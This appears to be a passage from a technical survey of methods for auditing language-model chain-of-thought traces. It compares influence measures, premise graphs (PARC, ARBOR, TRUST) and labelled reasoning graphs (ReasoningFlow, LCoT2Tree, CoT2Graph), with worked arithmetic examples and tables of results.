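A step can also be logically necessary and still have zero advantage. If the model would always calculate 4 × 12 correctly at some point, writing "4 × 12 = 48" doesn't change the expected answer, even though step 5 needs the result. An auditor who checks only the influential steps could therefore miss an error in a routine one.

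In correct responses, uncertainty management was again among the step types most likely to matter. Active computation was also among them when the small model used its reasoning mode, although Bogdan and colleagues had found it relatively unimportant. The studies used different models, measures and ways of dividing the text, so the ranking of sentence types in one setting may not hold in another.

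### Cost

Resampling takes a lot of compute. At 100 rollouts per sentence, a 144-sentence trace needs 14,400 rollouts. If a typical rollout is half the length of a 4,200-token trace, the model must generate about 30 million tokens to analyse a single response. Du and colleagues excluded about a fifth of the reasoning-mode responses because they were too long. Resampling also becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same sentence. Bogdan and colleagues warn that counterfactual importance is noisy when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning.

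With AttriCoT, the model reads the trace only about once per unit. For 150 units, it would read about 630,000 tokens and generate none. But this method can't show whether the model would have reached 19 bits without sentence 13.

Macar and colleagues suggest resampling only at well-chosen positions. A classifier might help choose them, at least when the answer is wrong. Du and colleagues trained models to predict influential steps from the text and examined the 0.5% of steps that the models ranked highest. On new responses to familiar kinds of problem, 55% to 60% of the stronger models' top-ranked steps were influential when the response was wrong, compared with 8% to 16% when it was right. Part of this success may come from an easy cue, because the influential step in a wrong response is often the sentence that states the final answer.

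## Premise graphs and step-by-step checking

Influence links don't show whether a step is correct, so an auditor also has to check each step against what it relies on. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) use a language model to identify the premises of each step, then judge the step against those premises alone. The result is a graph of support links called a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC). The method needs only the text of the trace.

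### Premises and inherited errors

A premise can be any earlier step or the question itself, which counts as step 0. For a step s and a set of premises P, let F(s | P) be 1 if P is enough to check whether s is correct, and 0 if it isn't. The premises must meet two conditions:

F(s | P) = 1

F(s | P without p) = 0 for every p in P

The premises are thus sufficient, and each is necessary. A false step such as "4 × 12 = 46" can also have premises, because the question contains everything needed to check it.

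In another invented example, a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each, gives away 18 rolls and sells the rest for $2 each. Flour costs $9 and butter $6. A model works out the profit:

| Step | Text | Premises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 12 = 46 rolls | Question | Mathematical error |
| 2 | 46 − 18 = 28 rolls to sell | Question, step 1 | Accumulation error |
| 3 | 28 × 2 = $56 from sales | Question, step 2 | Accumulation error |
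| 4 | 9 + 6 = $15 for ingredients | Question | Correct |
| 5 | 56 − 15 = $41 profit | Steps 3 and 4 | Accumulation error |

To reach these verdicts, the model first checks the arithmetic of each step in isolation and finds the error in step 1. It then checks whether each step follows from its premises, which it is told to assume are correct. Step 2 passes both checks because 46 − 18 is 28. Finally, a program follows the arrows and labels a step an accumulation error if it looks correct but has an incorrect premise.

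The auditor can now correct step 1, recalculate steps 2, 3 and 5, and leave step 4 unchanged. Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first error, so they would not have judged whether step 4 was correct.

### Finding the premises

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on 607 solutions that Llama 3.1 8B originally wrote for problems from four mathematics datasets. Of these, 203 had the right final answer, 214 had a wrong one, and 190 were correct solutions into which GPT-4o had inserted an error. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference premises and error labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels.

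The table gives precision (the share of premises the model named that are in the reference), then recall (the share of reference premises that the model named).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% / 89% | 51% / 82% | 55% / 80% | 54% / 81% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% / 98% | 70% / 97% | 71% / 97% | 73% / 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67% / 64% | 56% / 60% | 63% / 73% | 56% / 62% |
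| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% / 95% | 73% / 89% | 74% / 91% | 76% / 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% / 86% | 58% / 69% | 60% / 74% | 61% / 77% |
| GPT-4o | 86% / 94% | 69% / 90% | 71% / 92% | 75% / 90% |

The larger models found about 90% or more of the premises, but outside GSM8K, roughly a quarter to a third of the links they drew were not in the reference.

These scores come from asking for all the premises of a step at once. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about each pair of steps separately, which would take 10 requests instead of 5 for the five-step example and 10,296 instead of 144 for a 144-sentence trace. The extra requests mostly made the graph worse. On correct GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o's recall rose from 94% to 99%, but its precision fell from 89% to 75%. On solutions with an inserted error, recall fell from 95% to 79% and precision from 83% to 67%.

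The models often named indirect dependencies when they saw only two steps. In the baker's example, a model might link step 1 to step 3, although step 3 uses only the 28 from step 2.

### Checking steps against their premises

The next table compares two ways of labelling steps as correct, wrong or an accumulation error. The first number is the model's accuracy when given the question and all earlier steps, and the second is its accuracy when given the premises it had identified.

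| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% → 65% | 60% → 55% | 55% → 59% | 59% → 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% → 82% | 70% → 75% | 64% → 73% | 69% → 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% → 70% | 56% → 66% | 56% → 65% | 56% → 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64% → 79% | 65% → 76% | 63% → 70% | 65% → 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63% → 81% | 68% → 77% | 63% → 74% | 62% → 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% → 72% | 63% → 69% | 65% → 70% | 64% → 73% |
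| GPT-4o | 69% → 80% | 67% → 76% | 69% → 73% | 69% → 79% |

Accuracy rose in every case but one, but the two conditions differ in more than the amount of context. With the full context, the model had to choose among all the labels in a single reply. PARC asks separate questions about arithmetic and logic, and uses a program to identify accumulation errors. Accuracy improved most on accumulation errors. On the GSM8K solutions that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong by itself, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12% of these errors with the full context and 58% with PARC. Its accuracy on other errors rose from 61% to 75%. Isolating the benefit of a shorter context would require asking the same separate questions with the full context.

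PARC also raised more false alarms. On MATH solutions with the right answer, accuracy fell from 96% to 78% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 91% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 99% to 92%.

All the models did better on inserted errors than on natural ones, so a test that uses only inserted errors would overstate how well a checker works.

### Missing links, extra links and missing premises

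Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall more important than precision. If the link from step 1 to step 2 is missing, the checker receives "46 − 18 = 28" with no source for the 46, and may report a second error when there is only one. If it instead accepts the subtraction, the program has no path from the mistake to steps 2, 3 and 5, and marks all three as correct. An extra premise usually only adds one more sentence to the checker's input.

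But an extra link can also cause a sound step to be marked as an error. For example, a false link from step 1 to step 4 would get the correct ingredient cost labeled an accumulation error. Such links seem to have had little effect in the experiments, since replacing the models' premises with the reference ones changed the accuracy of three large models by at most 3.5 percentage points. That may be because the graphs were nearly linear. The average chain had 7.3 steps and a longest path of 6.0, so most steps after an error depended on it anyway.

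Revisions are riskier because PARC has no link for a step that rejects another. For the step "Wait, 4 × 12 is 48, not 46" in the baker's earlier trace, a model might name the wrong product, 46, as a premise because the step mentions it. The program would then label the correction and everything that follows from it as accumulation errors.

Sometimes a step depends on a premise that appears nowhere in the text. Suppose a solution applies Pythagoras' theorem to a triangle, but neither the question nor any earlier step establishes that the triangle is right-angled. The instructions for the reference labels treat general mathematical principles as part of step 0, the question, so the theorem becomes a link to step 0. The right angle has no node, so no set of earlier steps is enough to justify the step. The checker may flag an unsupported assumption, or it may supply the missing fact itself and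 accept the step. Measuring recall can't reveal such gaps, because the reference premises also come only from the question and the earlier steps.

### Later tests of premise checking

Several later systems also check small units against named premises. Chen and colleagues use almost the same premise-finding instructions in ReasonDiag, an interactive tool for diagnosing traces. *NCV* (2025) splits steps into single assertions and checks each one. *Graph of Verification* (2025) orders the steps so that every premise comes before the steps that use it.

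One example in *Graph of Verification* shows why checking should continue after the first error. Someone starts in 1st place, falls back 5 places, moves ahead 2, falls back 3 and moves ahead 1. The trace lists the successive places as 6th, 8th, 11th and 12th. The move to 8th is wrong, because moving ahead 2 from 6th leads to 4th. The move to 11th is valid but starts from the wrong place. The move to 12th goes in the wrong direction again, and a checker that stopped at 8th would miss this second mistake.

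Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, tested PARC on 400 GSM8K solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. The table shows how often each method located that step and how often it accepted a correct solution.

| Model | Errors located, whole trace | Errors located, PARC | Correct traces accepted, whole trace | Correct traces accepted, PARC |
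|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46% | 58% | 98% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66% | 69% | 93% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 64% | 94% | 89% |

PARC clearly improved localization only for the weakest checker, where it also caused more false alarms. The whole-trace scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so differences in prompting may explain part of the gap. Still, these results support premise checking much less strongly than the original results did.

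The same paper points out that the first step a checker rejects may not be where the error began. An early misreading can look acceptable until a later step exposes it. The paper's method, PRO, therefore also checks whether each step can serve as a basis for the next. It then shortlists up to five possible sources of the error, rewrites each and tests whether the inconsistency disappears. PRO located 68% to 81% of the errors, at least as many as any other method tested with the same model. On medical reasoning it located only 27% to 42%.

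### ARBOR and the state of the reasoning

A few premises may not be enough to determine whether a step is a mistake. In a long trace, the model may be working under a temporary assumption or returning to an idea it has already ruled out. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reconstructs the state of the reasoning before every step, including the results so far and the branches still open.

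A language model labels each step with one of seven operations, such as deriving, assuming, verifying or rejecting. It also translates the content into a fixed format, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same fact. A program then applies the operations one by one to build a tree in which each node stores the whole state at that point. Rules compare each new step with the tree to detect eleven kinds of failure.

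In one puzzle about who lives in which house, the model considered two cases from step 66 onwards. At step 86 it abandoned the second case, which could still have led to the solution. At step 90 it contradicted the assumption behind the first case, and at step 112 it correctly rejected that case. A process reward model missed the contradiction and flagged the correct rejection instead. ARBOR records a rejection as a closed branch, which lets it distinguish a justified change of direction from a premature one.

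Four annotators reviewed steps that ARBOR and simpler methods had flagged in traces by Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning problems. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Failure | ARBOR | Best simpler signal |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported deduction | 78% / 80% | 11% / 11% |
| Searching on after a correct solution | 77% / 87% | 11% / 13% |
| Abandoning a branch or goal too early | 32% / 71% | 27% / 62% |

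ARBOR's advantage is large for unsupported deductions and small for abandoned branches. Recall here was measured only on errors that at least one method flagged, so true recall could be lower.

Li and colleagues also found that traces with a deduction that the established results didn't permit had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, compared with traces of the same length on the same task. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of these deductions. Wrongly rejecting a good branch didn't raise the odds of a wrong answer, but it typically led the model to use 37.5% of the trace's tokens on other work. Between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained a correct solution at some point.

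The program needs exact rules for deciding whether a deduction follows and whether a branch can still succeed. It can compute both for these puzzles, but not for a medical argument or an open-ended proof. Li and colleagues also tuned the labelling to the Qwen3 models, so another model family would need new tuning and validation. They have not tested whether the tree helps people find errors.

### The graph as an output

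Mistakes in the graph carry over into all these checks. Liu and colleagues therefore test the graph itself in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They treat the graph as a model output, not as a record of hidden computation. An arrow between two sub-questions is correct if answering one requires the answer to the other.

A model can draw the arrows correctly and still get the steps wrong, so a tidy graph is weak evidence that its contents are correct. When the researchers supplied only the sub-questions and source paragraphs, GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 for its arrows but 0.47 for its intermediate answers. Llama 3.1 70B scored lower for arrows, at 0.91, but higher for answers, at 0.63.

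Even when Llama 3.1 70B received the correct sub-questions and answers, 19% of its graphs replaced a real dependency with a shortcut, often one straight to the final question. An auditor tracing an error back along a shortcut could miss the step where the error began. The same model also did worse on longer questions when it had to build the whole graph, recovering 78% of the dependencies for two-step questions and 34% for four-step questions.

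To see how much wrong arrows matter, Liu and colleagues used the graph to calculate confidence in an answer. They sampled each step ten times for each combination of answers to the steps it depends on, and combined the results:

P(final answer = y) = Σ Π P(aᵢ | answers to the steps that i depends on)

The product covers all the steps, and the sum covers all combinations of intermediate answers. Suppose the first step gives A in 8 of 10 samples and B in the other 2. If the final answer is y in 9 of 10 samples after A and 1 of 10 after B, the confidence in y is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. If the arrow from the first step to the last is missing, the model answers the last step without the first result, and the calculation no longer makes sense.

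On 446 questions where Llama's graph was a valid DAG but differed from the reference, using its arrows lowered the answer score from 0.66 to 0.60. When the researchers merely included the graph in the model's prompt, wrong arrows made almost no difference, but correct arrows also helped little.

When the arrows were correct, the calculation also helped locate errors. Liu and colleagues defined the root cause as the first wrong step whose inputs were all right, such as the baker's step 1. In 70% of the wrong answers, the root cause was the step with the lowest confidence. But these questions need only two to four steps, so guessing would also succeed fairly often. The result also depends on a reference graph that an auditor wouldn't normally have.

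### TRUST and divided audits

Support links also let auditors divide the checking. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) splits a trace into five levels: goal, strategy, tactic, step and operation. Programs check simple operations such as 4 × 12, language models check most reasoning steps, and people check the hardest ones. Each auditor sees only a few segments, which is meant to stop outsiders from copying a company's model by collecting its full traces. Auditors vote on each segment, a blockchain records the votes, and those who vote wrongly can lose money.

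A later version, *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), handles inherited errors by marking every step that depends on a failed step as invalid, without checking it. This saves work, but in the ranking example the system would miss the second mistake because the first would already have invalidated that step. PARC avoids this by checking each step for its own errors before it follows the arrows to find inherited ones.

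If k auditors vote independently and each is right with probability p, the chance of at least q correct votes is

Σ C(k, c) × pᶜ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᶜ, summed from c = q to k

where C(k, c) is the number of ways to choose c auditors from k. Huang and colleagues illustrate their guarantees with language models that err 5% of the time. With three such auditors and two votes required, the panel is right 99% of the time. In their own experiment, however, the best single model was right only 67.7% of the time. At that rate the panel would reach about 75%, and less if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

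On 200 annotated traces, TRUST reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among models. When the researchers flipped 20% of the votes, TRUST fell to 63.4% and the majority vote to 61.4%, a gap smaller than the variation between TRUST's runs. In another test, TRUST scored 34.1% and GPT-OSS-20B alone scored 60.9%, although that model was strongly biased towards its own traces.

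Dividing a trace this way is slow because building the graph takes five stages, each of which can take a language model 30 to 90 seconds. Dividing the trace also attracts auditors who approve everything, which is profitable when 70% to 85% of segments are correct. Huang and colleagues propose planting known errors to catch these auditors.

They also ran a small experiment in which 15 computer science doctoral students audited solutions to ten GSM8K problems. The students working with programs and language models in TRUST achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for a human-only audit. When the researchers cut the traces into random or fixed-length pieces instead, the score was 0.40. This suggests that the way a trace is divided matters, but ten easy problems are too few to measure the benefit reliably. The human-only audit also differed from TRUST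 in both how the trace was divided and who audited it. Because each auditor saw only fragments, the experiment doesn't test whether a person can find errors by following the arrows of a graph.

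## ReasoningFlow, CoT2Graph and the recording of revisions and loops

A premise graph has no arrow for a step that rejects an earlier one, so a program that follows its arrows can misclassify a correction as another error. Two newer kinds of graph are designed to record such revisions. In *ReasoningFlow*, whose full version appeared in June 2026, every arrow points forward and has a label such as "verify" or "attack". In November, *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoT2Graph, which merges steps that repeat each other. Merging shortens the graph but can create loops.

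### Trees that branch when a model backtracks

Some earlier methods turned a trace into a tree, in which every node except the first has exactly one parent. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built such trees with LCoT2Tree, a five-stage tool.

1. A language model condenses the trace into a numbered sketch of its main steps.
2. A program splits the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
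3. The language model matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. It labels each thought by its relation to the one before: continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying.
5. A program builds the tree. If a thought belongs to a later sketch step than the previous thought, it becomes that thought's child. Otherwise, the program returns to the most recent node at the level above and starts a new branch there.

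Suppose the sketch for the baker's problem is "multiply, then subtract". The wrong product, 46, and the wrong result, 28, form one branch. The correction to 48 belongs to the multiplication step, so the program returns to the root and starts a second branch, which ends at 30. The backtracking label records that the model went back, but no arrow connects the correction to the 46 it replaces. A tree also can't show a step that uses results from two separate branches, such as a profit calculated from sales and costs.

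Jiang and colleagues then trained a graph neural network, a classifier that learns from a graph's nodes and arrows, to predict whether a trace had reached the right answer. Half of the traces had. For five reasoning models, the classifier averaged 71% to 77% accuracy, 4 to 8 percentage points better than a classifier that used only the length of the trace. The branching of a trace therefore contains some information about whether it succeeded, but this doesn't show where an error occurred.

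*ReasoningLens* (2026) also draws a trace as a tree, with different arrows for backtracking and for verification separate from the main line of reasoning. Trees are easy to read, but they omit many dependencies. Turning the graphs in *ReasoningFlow* into nested trees without crossing arrows would require deleting about 43% of the arrows.

### Labelled steps and arrows

A node in *ReasoningFlow* is a sentence, or part of a sentence if its clauses do different jobs. For example, the scheme splits a sentence that calculates x and then proposes to double-check it. There are eight types of node:

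- **Planning** announces what the model will do next.
- **Fact** introduces knowledge that comes from neither the question nor an earlier step.
- **Reasoning** derives something from earlier nodes.
- **Restatement** repeats the question or an earlier node.
- **Assumption** introduces a premise that may not be true.
- **Example** illustrates a general point.
- **Reflection** expresses a judgement or feeling about an earlier node.
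- **Conclusion** answers the question, perhaps only provisionally.

The user's question gets its own type, called context. Arrows have 14 possible labels:

| Label | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|
| infer | a premise | what follows from it |
| execute | a plan | the step that carries it out |
| restate | a statement | a later copy or paraphrase |
| elaborate-fact | a general fact | a more specific one |
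| exemplify | a general point | an example of it |
| proceed | a reason for a plan | the plan |
| verify | a statement | a plan to check it |
| decompose | a plan | a part of that plan |
| backtrack | a plan | an alternative plan |
| positive, negative, uncertain | a step | a reflection that approves, rejects or doubts it |
| support | a statement | a separately derived step that agrees with it |
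| attack | a statement | a step that contradicts or corrects it |

The "support" label is narrower than the term "support link". The arrows that show what a step rests on are mostly labelled "infer".

The scheme might label an invented version of the baker's trace as follows. The question is again how many rolls are left after the baker fills 4 trays of 12 and sells 18.

| Step | Text | Type | Incoming arrows |
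|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 12 = 46 rolls. | Reasoning | infer from the question |
| 2 | Hmm, 46 seems odd. | Reflection | uncertain from step 1 |
| 3 | Let me check it by dividing 46 by 12. | Planning | verify from step 1 |
| 4 | Or I could add 12 four times. | Planning | backtrack from step 3 |
| 5 | 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 48, not 46. | Reasoning | execute from step 4, infer from the question, attack from step 1 |
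| 6 | 48 − 18 = 30, so 30 rolls are left. | Conclusion | infer from the question and step 5 |

The model returns to its first claim several times, but the graph has no loop because each return is a new node. The labels distinguish doubts, checks and corrections. If the addition had given 46 again, the arrow from step 1 to step 5 would be labeled "support" instead of "attack".

The labels also solve the problem that corrections cause in a premise graph. A program that follows only the "infer" arrows back from the answer reaches step 5 and the question, but not step 1. If it followed every arrow, it would also reach step 1 through the check, and might treat 46 as a premise of the answer.

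The rule that arrows run forward fits a model that writes from left to right. But if a model first states that 30 rolls are left and gives the calculation in the next sentence, the calculation can't be a premise of the answer in this graph, even though a reader might see it as one.

Repeated statements need a rule too, because a later step could depend on any of the copies. A June 2025 preview of *ReasoningFlow* tells annotators to link the step to whatever its pronouns and symbols refer to, usually in the same paragraph, and otherwise to the earliest copy. The later copies stay in the graph as separate nodes.

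### Agreement between annotators

Four of the researchers annotated 31 mathematics and science traces by hand, two people to each trace. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Correcting for chance matters for arrows because most pairs of steps have no arrow, so two annotators would agree on most pairs even if they placed their arrows at random. Alpha was 0.89 for the types of node and 0.92 for the arrows and their labels. These scores are high, but the annotators had designed the scheme themselves and worked from the same division of the text into nodes. Outsiders who also had to divide the text would probably agree less.

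The researchers then used language models to annotate 1,260 traces written by three reasoning models and two ordinary ones, about 248,000 steps in total. For node types and for arrows, they chose the model that best matched the human graphs. The node model scored an F1 of 0.865, but the arrow model scored only 0.646. The arrow model's alpha was 0.68, compared with 0.92 between humans. The arrow model failed repeatedly on 289 traces, so the cheaper node model, which scored 0.583 for arrows, drew the arrows for those.

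When a person reviewed 30 of the automatic graphs and corrected only what seemed wrong, the arrows scored 0.869. This figure is probably too high, because a reviewer may accept an arrow they wouldn't have drawn. The difference matters when an auditor follows several arrows in a row. If each arrow independently had a 65% chance of being right, a path of three would be entirely right about 27% of the time, compared with about 66% if each had an 87% chance.

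Annotation cost about $2,600 in total, or roughly $2 a trace.

### Wrong steps that no conclusion rests on

The researchers then used the graphs to study what happens to wrong steps. They adapted premise checking, having a language model judge each reasoning step using only the question and the nodes within two arrows of that step. They sorted the wrong steps into three groups. An "unused" error is not a premise of any conclusion, even indirectly. A "neglected" error feeds into a correct answer, and a "faithful" error feeds into a wrong one.

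| Reasoning model and task | Wrong steps | Unused | Fed a correct answer | Fed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, mathematics | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B, mathematics | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B, science | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B, science | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |

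*ReasoningFlow* reports that 79.6% of wrong steps were unused, 6.0% led to a correct answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one. These figures match simple averages of the six rows, so the 61 wrong steps in one row count as much as the 3,398 in another. Pooling all the wrong steps gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%.

An auditor who flagged every wrong step would therefore mostly flag steps that don't explain a wrong answer. If a set of traces contained 50 wrong steps in these proportions, about 40 would be unused, 3 would feed correct answers and 7 would lead to wrong ones. Starting at the answer and following the premises back would be quicker. The proportions combine traces with right and wrong answers, so they would differ for an auditor who already knew that the answer was wrong. They also differ between models. For Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which aren't reasoning models, only 39% and 29% of the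 errors in science problems were unused.

These results depend on the judgements of language models, so the researchers checked some of them by hand. Of 153 flagged errors, 61% were clearly errors, 19% were errors to some extent and 20% were not errors. They also examined 30 unused errors for missing arrows:

- In 12 cases, the model had moved on to another strategy.
- In 10, it had corrected the error.
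- In 3, it had rejected the assumption behind the step.
- In 2, the step was an irrelevant fact.
- In 3, the error was actually used, but the graph lacked the arrow.

When another language model, GPT-5.1, annotated DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, the share of unused errors barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share that fed into a correct answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors are unused is therefore fairly reliable, but the split among the remaining errors is much less certain.

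An auditor also can't rely on the model's own doubts to find errors. Of the steps that reasoning models criticized, 46% were correct, compared with 78% of the steps they approved. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was already correct in 64% of cases and the replacement in 84%. Corrections thus help on average, but an "attack" arrow doesn't prove that the earlier step was wrong. A step can also be deliberately false. In a proof by contradiction, the model assumes something false to refute it, and an auditor should judge the later steps by whether they follow from that assumption.

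An unused error may still have affected the answer. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, studied abandoned branches in traces by ten reasoning models. They asked a language model to draw each trace as a graph and mark the steps in failed attempts, then calculated

failed-step fraction = failed steps / all steps

Feng and colleagues generated 16 traces for each question, which let them compare answers without differences in question difficulty affecting the result. Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct for every model, in both mathematics and science. This correlation doesn't show that the failed steps caused the wrong answers, so they also removed failed branches from traces with wrong answers, and accuracy rose substantially. They conclude that an abandoned attempt still affects the model's later reasoning.

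"Failed" here means that the model gave up on the attempt, which may contain no wrong step. But an abandoned error could also influence the answer, even with no support path to it, because the error's text stays in the model's context. An auditor can therefore ignore unused errors when checking whether the answer is justified, but not when investigating why the model went wrong.

### Comparing the arrows with measured influence

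*ReasoningFlow* directly compares support and influence. The researchers calculated the attention-suppression scores from "Thought Anchors" for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and science problems. These scores measure how much a later step's token probabilities change when the model can't attend to an earlier step. The researchers then ranked pairs of steps by score and tested how well the top pairs matched the arrows in the graph. For comparison, they used a simple rule that connects each step to the nearest one, two, three or more steps before it.

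For both models and both tasks, the scores predicted the arrows better than chance but not clearly better than the simple rule.

Support and influence may simply differ. In the original baker's trace, for example, step 5 copies the layout of step 3 but doesn't use its result. To test this explanation, the researchers examined 30 pairs of steps that scored in the top 0.01% but had no arrow between them in the graph. In 7 cases, the annotating model had missed an arrow. In the other 23, the steps were either unrelated or connected only through other steps.

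This supports the explanation, but suppression scores include some indirect effects, so a high score for two steps connected through a third may reflect an indirect dependency rather than a disagreement between influence and support. The check also leaves out the opposite mismatch, where a step clearly uses a premise but the influence score is low.

Distance may explain much of the result. Neighbouring steps tend both to influence and to use each other, so any score that falls with distance will predict some of the arrows. The researchers cite earlier work in which distance alone added noise to measurements of this kind. A stricter test would compare only pairs of steps that are equally far apart, to show whether the scores contain any information beyond distance.

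The arrows may also be wrong, given the F1 score of 0.646. Random mistakes would make both the influence scores and the nearest-step rule look worse, so they can't easily explain why the two did equally well. But the annotating model was told that source steps usually lie close to the step that uses them. This may have led it to choose nearby steps too often, which would favour the nearest-step rule.

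All three explanations probably play a part. Attention suppression agreed only weakly with resampling, another way of measuring influence, so some of the mismatch probably comes from the scores themselves. The comparison covers only attention suppression, and paragraph deletion or resampling might match the arrows better. For now, an auditor shouldn't treat a high suppression score as evidence that a step served as a premise, or a missing arrow as evidence that a step had no effect.

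### How CoT2Graph creates loops

Banfi and colleagues also begin with arrows that run forward. A program splits the trace at words such as "However" and "Therefore", and joins fragments shorter than 100 characters to the next step. A language model with 8 billion parameters then compares each step with every later one. It labels the relation as inference, background, observation, reflection, repetition or none, and rates its strength from 0 to 10. The average trace from one of the models they studied had 62 steps and so required 1,891 comparisons, which took about 2.3 minutes on one graphics card.

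The program then merges steps connected by "repetition" arrows into a single node. All other arrows into or out of these steps now attach to the merged node. If several arrows then connect the same two nodes in the same direction, the program keeps only the strongest.

Suppose the baker's trace contains these three steps:

- **A:** 4 × 12 = 48 rolls.
- **B:** 48 − 18 = 30 rolls left.
- **C:** To check, 30 + 18 = 48 rolls.

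B uses A, and C uses B, so the arrows are A → B → C. If the language model decides that C repeats A, the program merges them:

AC → B → AC

The graph now has a loop, although the model wrote the three steps in a straight line.

The loop shows that the model returned to the number 48, but it no longer shows the order of the steps, so a reader can't tell whether the model used 48 to get 30 or 30 to get 48. Merging also hides the difference between repeating a claim and checking it. If C had been only "So there are 48 rolls", the program would still have merged it with A, even though C would then have been a repetition and not a check.

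Li and colleagues distinguish these cases in ARBOR. Their tree can also hold a claim in a single node, but the node lists the numbers of the steps that created or revisited it. The program separately records whether the model derived the claim again, restated it or checked it. In traces by Qwen3-8B, when the model rechecked a result and nothing the result depended on had changed, the verdict changed in under 5% of cases. A program that merges steps by their content would therefore probably treat many of these checks as repetitions.

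Merging steps doesn't always create loops. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) merges only unbroken chains of consecutive steps, so the graph gets shorter but all its arrows still run forward.

A wrong repetition label can also do more damage than other wrong labels, because it merges two different claims. The merging is transitive, so if the language model labels A as a repetition of D and D as a repetition of F, all three become one node, even if it did not label A as a repetition of F. About 11% of steps belonged to such groups. To validate the labels, Banfi and colleagues compared 95 of them with the majority view of three annotators: one of the researchers, an outside participant and an AI model. The language model agreed with the majority on 85% of the labels. But the label that creates the loops has the least evidence behind it. The majority found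 only two repetitions in the sample, because repetitions mostly occur in long traces, which were too expensive to annotate.

### Numbering the versions of a claim

The loop disappears if each statement of a claim keeps its own node and gets a version number:

| Node | Content | Incoming arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Total, version 1 | 4 × 12 = 48 | from the question |
| Left, version 1 | 48 − 18 = 30 | from total, version 1 |
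| Total, version 2 | 30 + 18 = 48 | from left, version 1; "agrees with" from total, version 1 |

This always works for a written trace because every arrow then runs forward in the text. The merged node AC allowed a loop because it had two positions, 1 and 3.

The numbered versions also show whether a check is independent of the number it tests. Here a path leads from the first version of the total, through the 30, to the second version, so the check relied on the number it was meant to test. If the model had started with 46, it would have got 28 rolls left, and 28 + 18 is 46 again. The check could catch a mistake in the subtraction, but not in the multiplication. If the model had added 12 four times instead, no path of premises would lead from version 1 to version 2, and their agreement would be evidence that the product was correct.

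Version numbers help with revisions too. If version 1 of the total is 46 and version 2 is 48, an arrow labelled "replaces" can connect them. Each later step gets an arrow from the version it uses, which would expose a step that still relied on 46 after the correction. *ReasoningFlow* already stores most of this information in its "restate", "support" and "attack" arrows. Separate versions make the graph longer, although a viewer could stack the versions of a claim and open them only when needed.

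Loops also complicate the analysis in CoT2Graph. Banfi and colleagues wanted to find steps that a model wrote before their prerequisites. Their program removes irrelevant and redundant steps, then tries to visit each remaining step after everything it depends on. When a loop makes this impossible, the program deletes the weakest arrow blocking it and counts this as a skipped prerequisite. Skipped prerequisites were about 7 percentage points more common at hallucinated steps (those with an error or an unsupported claim) than at correct ones.

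Before merging, however, all the arrows run forward, so no step can come before its prerequisite. The program can get stuck only in a loop that merging created. In the example above, the total of 48 might count as written before its prerequisite, the 30, even though the model first calculated the total from the question. The result may therefore mean that models return more often to steps they got wrong, rather than that they skipped anything.

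### What CoT2Graph predicts

Like LCoT2Tree, CoT2Graph uses a graph neural network to predict whether the final answer is right. The network receives the position of each step and the pattern, labels and strengths of the arrows, but no text. Banfi and colleagues tested it on graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
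| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
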